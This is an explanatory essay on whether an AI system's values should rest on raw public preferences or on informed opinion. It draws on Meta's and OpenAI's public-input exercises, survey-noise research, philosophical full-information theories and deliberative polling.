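# Informed opinion or raw public preference: whose answers should set an AI system's values?

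## How the public is asked what an AI system should do

Companies that build AI chatbots have to decide which requests the chatbots refuse, how they handle disputed questions, and what they do with the things users tell them. Some now put part of these decisions to the public. *Value elicitation* means asking people what an AI system should do, so that the answers can shape its rules or its training. People often answer without preparation, and some change their minds once they learn more. Anyone using the answers therefore has to decide whether people's informed views should count for more than their initial ones.

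A forum that Meta, the owner of Facebook, held in October 2023 illustrates the difference between informed opinion and raw preference. Meta's partners asked 393 people in the United States whether a chatbot should be allowed to use people's past conversations to give them the best experience, even without telling them. Participants answered before and after a weekend of reading arguments, talking in small groups and questioning experts. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that support fell from 43.7% to 34.0%, while opposition rose from 35.7% to 51.8%. Participants also rated two milder versions of the proposal.

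| A chatbot should use past conversations... (US participants) | In favour, before | In favour, after | Against, before | Against, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even if the user is not informed | 43.7% | 34.0% | 35.7% | 51.8% |
| if the user is informed | 67.2% | 74.5% | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| if the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 67.3% | 78.0% | 12.0% | 9.1% |

So the participants turned against the secret use of past conversations, not against their use as such. Opposition to secret use grew by 16 points. In net terms, the fall in "do not know" answers from 10.4% to 3.9% accounts for about 6 of those points, and lost support accounts for nearly all the rest.

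In the first survey, more Americans supported the secret use of conversations than opposed it, but in the second a majority opposed it, so a developer would have to decide which answer to build on. The first is probably closer to what the rest of the country thinks, since other Americans did not spend a weekend on the subject. The second comes from people who had heard the arguments, though someone had to choose which arguments they heard.

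A *raw preference* is the answer a person gives without a briefing or time to discuss the question. An *informed opinion* is the answer a person gives after learning the relevant facts and arguments. The term also covers an estimate of the answer a person would give after learning them.

### From answers to a trained model

Developers have reason to ask people what an AI system should do, even when the models are very capable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a capable model can infer a good deal from a short list of goals, especially where success has an objective test, as in mathematics, but somebody still has to decide which trade-offs between values to make.

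The developer first chooses whom to ask. It can hire crowdworkers or recruit a sample that matches a country's population in age, sex and education. Then it chooses what to give them, such as an open question, a policy proposal to rate or a set of chatbot responses to rank. The responses in the set matter a great deal because people can only rank what they see. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* argues for sets of deliberately varied responses, and finds that training methods learn people's differing preferences much better from them.

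Next the developer combines the answers, often by averaging them, and turns the result into something that training can use, either a written rule or a reward signal. Written rules can go in a *model specification*, a document that states how a company's models should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its version a constitution. A reward signal is a number that represents how good a response is, and training adjusts the model to increase it.

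The usual way to get a reward signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, the developer trains a second model on their choices, and that model scores the chatbot's responses during training (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*). Developers can also use written rules in training. In Anthropic's method, as Fortune (2026) describes it, the model uses the principles in its constitution to critique and revise its own responses.

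A comparison between two responses does not record why someone preferred one, how strongly, or whether they were thinking of their own convenience or the public good. Averaging then combines conflicting preferences into one score. To see what people ask for without being given options, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 open-ended answers in which English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was requested by 49% of them, and no other value was requested by more than a quarter. They meant different things by it, as some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to voice unpopular views.

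The answers were close to raw preferences. They averaged 40 words, and the median respondent spent 13 minutes on a survey of about 20 questions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore treat the answers as "top of mind" and suspect that recent media coverage and familiarity with AI influenced them.

A developer that wants knowledge to count for more has several options. It can teach people before asking them, as Meta's forum did. It can admit only people who meet some condition, such as familiarity with the subject. It can let everyone answer but give some answers more weight. Or it can use the answers it has to estimate what people would say if they knew more.

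### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OpenAI's largest published exercise of this kind did none of these things, so it is a useful example of asking people for their views without teaching them about the subject first. By February 2025, the company had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people. It acknowledged then that the pilots did not yet reflect broad perspectives, though early findings had already led to some changes in the Model Spec. It published the results of a fuller survey in August 2025.

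For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had picked because reasonable people might disagree about the ideal response. They ranked four candidate responses to each prompt and gave their reasons, without being asked to read the Model Spec. A model had written three of the responses to reflect different realistic opinions about how best to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time.

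OpenAI compared these rankings with its own rules by having GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, rank the same four responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around the limits of speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

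The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the rules. OpenAI points out that the rules leave much open and that a different model might interpret them differently. The ranker had also been trained on human preference data before it was given the Model Spec, which probably influenced how it interpreted the text. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the ranker had already learned about people's preferences, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the public approves of the rules themselves.

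OpenAI then tried two methods of turning rankings of particular responses into proposals for general rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher's method was better at subtle points (it caught one about indirect suicidal intent that the automated method missed) but would be hard to scale to many more people. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals from either method were what they had meant.

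### What the internal review kept and what it set aside

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing what participants wanted against safety policy, product changes already under way and practical limits on deployment. The reviewers also considered risks that the survey data could not show, such as whether a permissive rule would let someone use the model to manipulate people on a mass scale.

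One change that OpenAI accepted concerns political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, gives the wording before and after. The old text allowed general persuasive political content so long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that this holds whatever the topic, politician, party or campaign. The new wording is in the version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October. A user who wants a persuasive speech for Candidate X should get one. The change reads as a clarification of what the rule already meant, and OpenAI gave up little by accepting it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* entry for 12 September 2025 also mentions several other improvements based on the public input but does not describe them.

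In its review, OpenAI set aside two proposals that had public support. Many participants wanted the model to help with political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale, individualized political targeting, according to OwnYourAI. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. This matched OpenAI's existing position, but the company wanted more research and product work on safeguards first. OpenAI therefore disagreed with the participants only about tailored political content, and it has kept that position since. It also bars campaigns from using its products to create individualized or segmented messages for distribution, even when a human reviews each message before it goes out.

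An example in OpenAI's Model Spec shows why a person who looks at one conversation at a time might reach the opposite conclusion. A 41-year-old father of two daughters tells the chatbot that he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks it to change his mind. OpenAI wants the model to offer him only neutral information and general arguments for the other candidate, with nothing tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by posing as the person they want to manipulate. Nothing in the conversation itself would bring that risk to mind, and taken alone, the request seems harmless, even admirable.

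OpenAI acknowledges that participants in its survey judged differences in behaviour "in isolation, without weighing tradeoffs between principles". It gives the example that they could support erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot. It concludes that better methods would need more context and more time for deliberation.

The participants gave raw preferences, and people inside the company who had thought about manipulation at scale decided which ones to act on, so the knowledge that counted was the reviewers'. Nobody knows whether the participants would have dropped their support for tailored political content if someone had explained the risk, because the survey did not present that argument. The reviewers may well have been right, but they were also employees of a company with products to ship. Because their review weighed safety alongside deployment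 constraints, it is hard for an outsider to tell which consideration determined their decisions.

### How developers use public input in 2026

OpenAI has since gone back to the same participants. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) released a dataset built from the 2025 survey and meant to capture the reasons behind people's rankings. Participants had rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt, such as whether a response should present both sides, on a scale from -10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could also write their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts.

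To score a response, the researchers add up the criteria it satisfies and divide by the highest possible total. In the full version of the dataset, each criterion counts for its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with the same average rating but a single rater. When a participant wrote a criterion, only that participant rated it, so the formula gives an advantage to the criteria that OpenAI supplied.

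In a follow-up study, 982 people, including 685 from the original survey and 297 new recruits from 31 countries, ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking for about three quarters of the pairs, so they track the group's average preference better than any one member's. Hitzig and colleagues present the dataset as a tool for finding and debating disagreements, and they warn that its condensed version tends to reflect the dominant views among the participants. A developer can use the dataset to learn more about why people hold their raw preferences, but not what those people would think after a briefing.

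OpenAI keeps authority over the rules in its Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI counts public surveys as one source of feedback, along with feedback forms and published criticism. Its models do not fully follow the Model Spec, since training can lag behind the text or produce unintended behaviour. Even a change that the public asked for and OpenAI accepted may therefore take time to show in a chatbot's behaviour.

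Since its 2023 forum, Meta has shared the dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* through Facebook's account on the sharing site Hugging Face. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons of chatbot responses by annotators in five countries. It gives developers far more data than a weekend forum could, and they can use it directly in training, but such comparisons don't show what people would say after hearing the other side.

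Anthropic once experimented with a constitution drawn from the views of Americans, but now leans towards consulting people with relevant knowledge. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the current version, dates from January 2026. It states that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and it acknowledges feedback from colleagues and external reviewers. TechInformed reports that the company sought the views of outside experts during drafting and expects to do so again for later versions. Anthropic has also begun conversations with philosophers, clergy, lawyers, writers, psychologists and civic leaders, which it hopes might inform the constitution and the values it trains Claude to have. Anthropic chose these people, who have thought about such questions for years. Lawfare observes that it is still an open question whether outside readers will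 ever have real authority to amend the document.

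## Why an informed preference might count for more, and why it might not

One reason to want informed answers is that unprepared ones are partly noise. Researchers have found that people give opinions about things they have never considered, and that they give different answers to the same question on different days.

### How much of a raw answer is noise

The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), drew on interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing coins. Converse estimated from congressional voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept their position.

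People's first and second answers predicted their third equally well. If they had been changing their minds gradually, the second answer should have predicted the third better than the first did. Converse showed that a simple model, in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random, produces the equal predictions. If a share *s* of people never change and the rest toss a fair coin, the share who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting that equal to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.3, so on this simplified version about three people in ten had an opinion to report. The model fitted almost perfectly on a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electrical power, where Converse estimated that under 20% of the electorate had settled views. It fitted other questions a little less well, which he attributed to a small number of people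 changing their minds for a reason.

The same person could have firm views on one subject and none on another. People who brought up an issue unprompted in their interviews gave much more stable answers about it. So Converse's result is more about people answering questions outside the few subjects they follow than about ignorant people.

Invented topics allow a more direct test, because nobody can have a real opinion about a law that does not exist. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether they wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had made up. A third of respondents took a firm position, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a news item from the university. *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2023) reports that an explicit "don't know" option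 cut the share of invented opinions from around 30% to 10% in a later experiment by Bishop's group.

Andersen and colleagues ran their own version in Germany, asking 1,288 people online about six invented organisations. Half the respondents saw a "don't know" button and half could only skip the question. Among those without the button, about 85% gave an opinion of the "Environmental Court" and about 40% gave one of the "Herbert Schmaar Foundation", whose name offers no clue to its purpose. Among those with the button, the shares were about 64% and 8%.

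Researchers disagree about what these answers mean. People may pick at random to get through the survey, or they may guess what the organisation does and give a sincere view of that. Someone who approves of the Environmental Court would then be expressing approval of protecting the environment. Andersen and colleagues found that invented opinions tended to be given quickly, and the average answer took about three seconds, so few people can have been working out what a name meant. But answers differed greatly between the names, which suggests that people did respond to the words. We can infer something about a person's general sympathies from such an answer, but little about what they think of a particular rule.

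### The same moral question on another day

Nobody needs to have heard of a law to say which of two patients should get a kidney, so moral questions might seem safer. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people such choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of fictional patients, and six of the pairs were repeated in every session with the patients and their details in a different order. In one repeated pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had waited 5 years, while the second would gain 20 and had waited 7. The second would also be able to work more hours after the transplant but had fewer elderly relatives to support.

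The larger of their two studies recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who answered at least half the questions. On pairs where almost everyone agreed, people departed from their own usual answer 1% of the time or less. On the disputed pairs they did so 12% to 14% of the time, and only 5 of the 52 never wavered on any repeated pair. (Boerstler and colleagues give a range of 10% to 18% for controversial cases across both studies.)

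Carelessness does not seem to explain this. On the disputed pairs, people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case. They wavered most when the two patients were nearly equal by the priorities their other choices implied. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Models of the same person from different sessions matched on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with about 73% for models of different people. By this measure, people agreed with their earlier selves only slightly more than with strangers, though even a perfectly consistent decision rule scored only about 89%.

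In a follow-up with a bigger sample and more complicated patients, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time. Some appeared to simplify their approach over time, taking fewer of the patients' features into account, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that when a person's earlier and later preferences differ, which one an AI system should follow depends on why the person changed. They think a change caused by fatigue should not count, but a new view reached through reflection should. Developers usually cannot tell the reason for a change from a record of choices alone.

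Noise alone is a fairly weak argument for preferring informed opinion. The kidney participants could still have wavered if they had known every relevant fact, because the choices were close. If answers vary only at random, a developer can reduce the noise by asking the same person several times or asking more people, which costs much less than a weekend of briefings.

### What large numbers and shortcuts can do

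The best-known defence of raw opinion rests on asking more people. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, studied the American public's collective answers between 1935 and the late 1980s, not how individuals wavered. They found 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once with the same wording. On 58% of them, collective opinion moved by less than 6 percentage points, roughly the change needed to rule out sampling error. Of 173 questions asked often enough to reveal swings back and forth, only 18% showed any.

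Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people about a proposed rule, and only 300 have a settled view, 200 in favour and 100 against. The other 700 choose their answers by tossing a coin. On average, 350 of them land on each side, so the result is 550 to 450. Chance will rarely move either total by more than about 26 votes, so the majority among people with a view wins almost every time. But the random answers shrink a two-to-one margin to 55–45, so the developer learns which side is ahead but gets a poor idea of how far.

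This depends on the guesses being balanced. If 60% of the 700 lean against the rule because of how the question sounds, the result is 480 to 520 and the wrong side wins. Asking a million people would make the wrong result more certain. There is good reason to expect such leanings. In the German experiment, 69% of the people who had no "don't know" button approved of the Environmental Court and 17% disapproved. Andersen and colleagues also cite an older American study in which about two-thirds supported an invented Agricultural Trade Act.

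Page and Shapiro argue that survey answers cannot be coin tosses, because responses to different questions split in such different proportions. But opinions about the invented laws and courts are lopsided too, which weakens that argument. Their better evidence is that collective opinion changes in sensible ways. For example, support for spending on the space programme falls in recessions, and support for a military response rises after reports of an attack on American forces. But they also warn that the public can only respond to the information it gets, which is sometimes slanted or false, and errors from a shared source do not cancel out.

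Uneven knowledge creates a further problem. Scott Althaus found that the way knowledge is spread through society can make collective preferences reflect some people's opinions disproportionately, according to the Cline Center's summary of *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, his book on opinion surveys. A "don't know" option can make this worse while reducing noise, because poorer and less educated people tend to use it more. (If a developer knew who was likely to be right, it could weight people by their accuracy, but for that it needs questions with right answers.)

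A second defence of raw preference is that people can use shortcuts in place of detailed knowledge. Arthur Lupia, in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), studied Los Angeles voters who had just decided on five competing insurance reform proposals. Those who knew little about the proposals' contents but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like those who knew the details. Samuel Popkin, in *The Reasoning Voter* (1991), describes President Gerald Ford biting into a tamale in Texas without removing the husk. Mexican-American voters could reasonably infer, without reading his policy papers, that he knew little about their lives.

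How well a shortcut works depends on its source. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that when the polling company YouGov repeated the Cincinnati experiment in Britain, 18% of people gave an opinion on the imaginary act. Labour voters split 12% for repeal to 11% against. The split was 10% to 24% among Labour voters told that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, and 19% to 4% among those told that some Labour politicians did. The samples of each party's voters were small, but it is clear enough that the party label changed people's answers, even though the act didn't exist. Lupia's voters did well because the insurance industry knew what the proposals would do and the voters understood the industry's interests. Many questions about how a chatbot should behave probably don't have a source like that yet.

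The third defence is that ordinary people may know things that the people writing a briefing don't. Page and Shapiro describe a simple version of democratic theory that starts from the idea that citizens are the best judges of their own interests. A woman who shares a phone with a violent partner, for example, may object to a chatbot that keeps a visible history of her conversations, even though this sounds like a gain for privacy and most participants in Meta's forum liked the idea. Her answer might look uninformed to an expert in data protection, but she knows about a risk the expert has overlooked. A good briefing would include her experience, but only if the people writing it had thought to look for it.

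### What a person would want with full information

Even if a developer could remove all the noise, some people would still want things because of mistakes. Some philosophers and economists have argued that what a person would want without those mistakes is a better guide to what is good for them.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calls a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), separates a person's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences. True preferences are what the person would want if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), defines what is good for a person as what a fully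 informed version of them would want their actual, less informed self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him even though he has no desire for them.

These theories are attractive because they explain how people can be wrong about their own good without making anyone else the judge of it. Lonnie's doctor doesn't overrule his goals, because Lonnie wants to feel better and milk won't help.

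Information does less to resolve disagreement when people want different things. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are asked whether a chatbot should alert parents when a 16-year-old mentions self-harm. At first, all three believe alerts would make teenagers safer, and each scores that effect at +2. Ana cares only about safety, so she supports alerts at +2. Ben also thinks parents have a right to know, which adds 3, so he supports alerts at +5. Carla gives a teenager's privacy a weight of 3 against alerts, so she opposes them at −1.

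Now suppose good evidence shows that alerts are harmful because teenagers stop confiding in the chatbot, and the effect on safety is really −1. Everyone accepts the evidence. Ana's total falls to −1, so she changes sides. Ben's falls to +2 and Carla's to −4, so neither of them does. The evidence corrected Ana's mistaken belief about means. Ben and Carla now agree about every fact but still disagree about alerts, because they differ about ends.

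Facts can sometimes change a person's ends indirectly. Ben's belief in a parent's right to know may rest on assuming that parents respond with kindness, and it might weaken if he heard from teenagers whose parents had thrown them out. Brandt would see that as a desire failing to survive exposure to the facts. But such a change isn't guaranteed. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) follows the philosopher David Hume in holding that perfect information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including harming oneself or others. Harsanyi seems to have expected that information would not reliably remove malice, envy and sadism, since he excluded them by a separate rule.

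A briefing can change survey answers by teaching people facts or by changing what they value. When opposition to the secret use of past conversations grew at Meta's forum, some people may have learned how such data could leak, while others may have come to care more about consent, and the percentages do not distinguish between these causes.

### Whether there is an informed self to consult

Critics of full-information theories question whether anyone could be fully informed. David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that comparing possible lives properly would require knowing what each is like from the inside, and that no single mind could hold all of that knowledge at once. Part of living an Amish life, for instance, is not having lived any other way, so someone with vivid memories of a hundred other lives cannot know what that life is like. Living each life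 in turn and forgetting the others would not solve the problem, because the person would still have to remember them all at the end to compare them.

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds that people take in facts through their own character, and that this much information would change the character too, so the resulting person might be a stranger. It isn't obvious why a shy man who loves his village should defer to someone who has absorbed every possible experience and finds village life dull. Railton's version helps somewhat, because the informed self advises the actual man on what he should want instead of substituting its own tastes. But that advice might still mean nothing to him. Rosati's later paper, *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), proposes roughly that a person's idealised wishes count only if the person,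 thinking clearly in ordinary circumstances, would care about what they would want under ideal conditions.

Sobel's objection and the worry about strangers are much weaker when values are elicited through a deliberative poll, which surveys people before and after a briefing and discussion. Participants get a few facts and arguments about one question and don't have to become omniscient. After a weekend, a participant is recognisably the same person and can report whether she stands by her new answer.

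David Velleman objects in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the same fact can affect people's desires differently depending on how it is presented, and that no presentation has a better claim than the others to be complete. A briefing on self-harm alerts could give the number of teenagers affected or let one of them tell her story. Both versions could be accurate, and they might move opinion in opposite directions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about attempts to correct preferences for ignorance or bias. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information, and that decision depends on judgements about what matters that the preferences themselves cannot supply. Letting opposing sides write parts of the briefing reduces this problem but does not remove it.

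In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticize the very idea of correcting people's preferences. Economists who want to help people choose better often write as if each person contained a perfectly rational agent, whose true preferences would show in the person's choices if distortions were removed. Infante and colleagues see no psychological evidence for such an agent. For example, a cafeteria customer might take cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is. He may know everything about both desserts and make no error of reasoning, but find whichever one is in front of him more tempting. There may then be no fact about which one he "really" prefers.

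The kidney studies fit this picture well, since people wavered most on close calls, where there may have been no settled preference to find. But the objection leaves room for another defence of informed opinion, that people form preferences while thinking about a question and some ways of forming them are better than others. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested something close to this with 30 people at a Canadian university. A language model prompted participants to criticise examples of an agent's behaviour, guessed which features they were relying on and suggested others they might consider. A model that used these conversations predicted participants' later judgements 9% to 12% more accurately than one without the reflective dialogue. The sample was tiny, though, and some of the gain may come from better explanations rather than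 better-formed preferences.

If people construct preferences in this way, a developer that relies on informed opinion has to show that it helped people form their views fairly, because it can no longer claim to have uncovered what the public wanted all along.

### Preferences that have adapted to deprivation

People's preferences can adapt to what they are able to get, which is a problem for both raw and informed opinion. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen on a more serious form of this, in which people who have had little opportunity and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than people who grew up in comfort, and come to want less. An AI system that gives them what they ask for will help to perpetuate their deprivation.

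Information helps when people have adapted their preferences to a false belief about what is possible. Someone might accept a chatbot's secret use of her conversations because she assumes that every company does this and that objecting is pointless. She may change her answer when she learns that a product could work without it. Information helps much less when years without better options have shaped what she cares about, because she could learn about those options and still feel that they are for other people.

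Acting on this worry is risky, however. Lowering one's hopes can be a sensible response to a hard life, and an outsider who discounts a poor woman's stated wishes as "adapted" takes away one of the few kinds of influence she has. When preferences show signs of adaptation, it is safer to give people more options and ask them again.

### Gabriel's six targets

Because of these difficulties, Gabriel distinguishes six things that people might mean by aligning an AI system with human wishes. The table applies each of them to a man in debt who tells an AI assistant to spend his savings on lottery tickets.

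| What the assistant follows | What it does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Buys the tickets, exactly as told |
| Expressed intentions | Buys tickets, but leaves the rent money alone because he obviously meant it to |
| Revealed preferences | Sees that he has bought tickets every week for years, and buys more |
| Informed preferences | Does what he would want if he understood the odds, probably paying off some of the debt |
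| Interests or well-being | Does what is good for him, even if he would still want the tickets after learning the odds |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, which also takes account of his children and creditors |

The kind of preference an AI system is meant to follow affects the choice of training method. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) links revealed preferences to methods that infer goals from behaviour, and informed preferences to methods that try to correct for cognitive biases in people's choices. A more ambitious idea, extrapolated volition, would have an AI system work out what people would want if they knew and understood more. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since they can be misinformed, harmful or adapted to people's circumstances.

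Gabriel thinks informed preferences are an improvement but do not go far enough. They avoid many errors, but somebody has to decide which preferences count as informed, and a well-informed person can still want to hurt people. Following people's interests instead would better prevent harm to themselves and others, and people agree fairly widely on the main interests, such as health, security, education and relationships. But stealing may be in a person's interest, and looking at interests alone does not show whose should come first. He therefore favours principles based on values, which can leave people free to direct an AI system within limits that protect others. To settle whose values to use, he proposes looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection.

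Under this scheme, OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content was more than a correction of its participants' preferences, because even a fully informed participant might want the tool for her own campaign. The voters who would receive the messages have the most to lose, and their claims fall under values.

### Choosing without knowing one's own position

Knowing exactly what she would gain from a rule makes a campaigner's judgement worse in one respect. Some philosophers have therefore proposed withholding such information. John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, where they know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, race, sex, talents or religion. No one can then favour a principle because it suits them. Rawls thought they would protect basic liberties and allow inequalities only where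 these benefit the worst-off.

Harsanyi had used a similar device and reached a different conclusion. Neuman (2026) explains in *Justice After Identity* that someone who has an equal chance of being anyone and who maximises expected utility will choose the option with the highest average utility. Suppose four people harvest 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of wood, and an AI assistant can add 12 to the largest harvest or 8 to the smallest. The average harvest is 28 in the first case and 27 in the second. If each unit of wood adds the same utility, Harsanyi's chooser will add to the largest harvest. A chooser who gives extra weight to the worst outcome, out of caution or fairness, will add to the smallest.

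Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this experimentally in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023). Across five studies, 2,508 people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group gather wood from fields, some with many trees and others with few. The assistant could either maximise the group's total, mostly by helping in the dense fields, or help the worst-off. Some participants knew which field they would have when they chose, and others chose before finding out.

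The people behind the veil more often chose to help the worst-off. Neither their attitude to risk nor their politics adequately explained this, and they mentioned fairness more often when giving their reasons. They were also more likely to stand by their choice in a later round, when they knew their position and some of them stood to gain by switching. Withholding a fact therefore made their preferences more stable under pressure, which is one test that matters for value elicitation.

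Weidinger's participants had an easier task than Rawls's imagined choosers because they actually did not know which field they would get. People asked about the rules for a real chatbot already know who they are. Neuman reviews critics who doubt that anyone can set this knowledge aside, since a rich person who tries to reason impartially still has a lifetime's experience of being rich. Some of them also doubt that people should try, because a person who sets aside her race may also set aside what she knows about racism. Similarly, if the woman who shares a phone with a violent partner answers as though she could be anyone, she may leave out the one thing she knows that the developer does not.

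## Teaching people before asking them: deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to estimate what a whole population would think about an issue if everyone had time to study it, argue about it and question experts. The idea goes back to George Gallup, who developed modern opinion polling in the 1930s. Gallup expected newspapers, radio and polls to turn the country into a New England town meeting, where citizens would hear the debate through the media and answer through the polls (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005). Polls let people answer, but most respondents had not followed the debate. Fishkin's solution was to bring a sample of people, small enough to fit in a hotel, together for an actual meeting.

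Most of the evidence about deliberative polls comes from the people who run them. Fishkin has co-written most of the main studies. He and his colleagues have trademarked "Deliberative Polling", and the fees help fund their research. But they publish detailed results, so outsiders can check some of their conclusions.

### How a deliberative poll works

The organisers start with a random sample of the population, usually a few hundred people, because an open meeting would attract activists and people with strong opinions. They pay for travel and a hotel, and often add a fee, to persuade people who care little about politics to come.

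Everyone in the sample answers a questionnaire before seeing any material from the project. This records their raw preferences and lets the organisers check whether the people who turn up differ from those who stay at home.

Participants then receive *briefing materials*, which set out the facts, the main proposals and the arguments for and against each one. Organisers provide these because people who choose their own reading mostly pick sources they already agree with. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the subject checks the briefing for accuracy and balance, so both depend heavily on who sits on the committee.

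At the event, participants spend most of their time in groups of about ten to twenty. The organisers assign people to groups at random, so that they meet others they would rarely talk to at home. A trained moderator keeps their own opinions private and makes sure that the group discusses the arguments on both sides. Each group agrees on questions for panels of experts or politicians who disagree with one another. This lets participants hear competing answers and ask about things the briefing left out.

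Finally, participants fill in the original questionnaire again in private, which protects anyone who disagrees with the rest of their group. They never vote as a group and do not have to agree on anything. A deliberative poll is one kind of *mini-public*, a small group that organisers choose to resemble a population and bring together to deliberate. Some other kinds, such as citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies, usually have to produce a joint recommendation. Luskin and others point out in *Deliberative Distortions?* that having to decide together may alter the effects of the discussion.

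Where they can, the organisers also recruit a *control group* of people who answer both surveys but get no briefing and join no discussion. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 40% to 52% among participants and from 40% to 43% in the control group. The estimated effect of the event is then 9 points rather than 12, because support would probably have risen by the other 3 anyway, through news or chance. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is a safe assumption when people are assigned to the groups at random but less so when the groups are recruited separately.

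### Crime in Britain, 1994

The first deliberative poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) reports that interviewers questioned 869 people and persuaded 301 of them to come for the weekend. The 301 were much like the rest in background and opinions, but they knew more. On five of the eight factual questions, they were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to answer correctly before the event began. During the weekend they spent five and a half hours in small groups, three hours questioning experts and two hours questioning members of parliament from the three main parties.

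Average opinion changed by a statistically significant amount on 35 of 52 questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, and support for a suspect's right to silence under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. Support for the death penalty (3.80 before and 3.79 after) and for making prison life tougher hardly changed. Luskin and colleagues suggest that participants still favored harsh punishment afterward, but somewhat less than before.

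Individuals changed their minds more than these averages suggest. Only 58% gave the same answer about the death penalty both times, although the average did not change. Some of this movement was probably the kind of noise that Converse found in the 1960s, but nobody can say how much because this poll had no control group. Noise does not explain why opinion shifted significantly on 12 of the 16 questions about punishment, becoming less punitive each time. Something in the news could have caused that, though Luskin and colleagues knew of no likely candidate.

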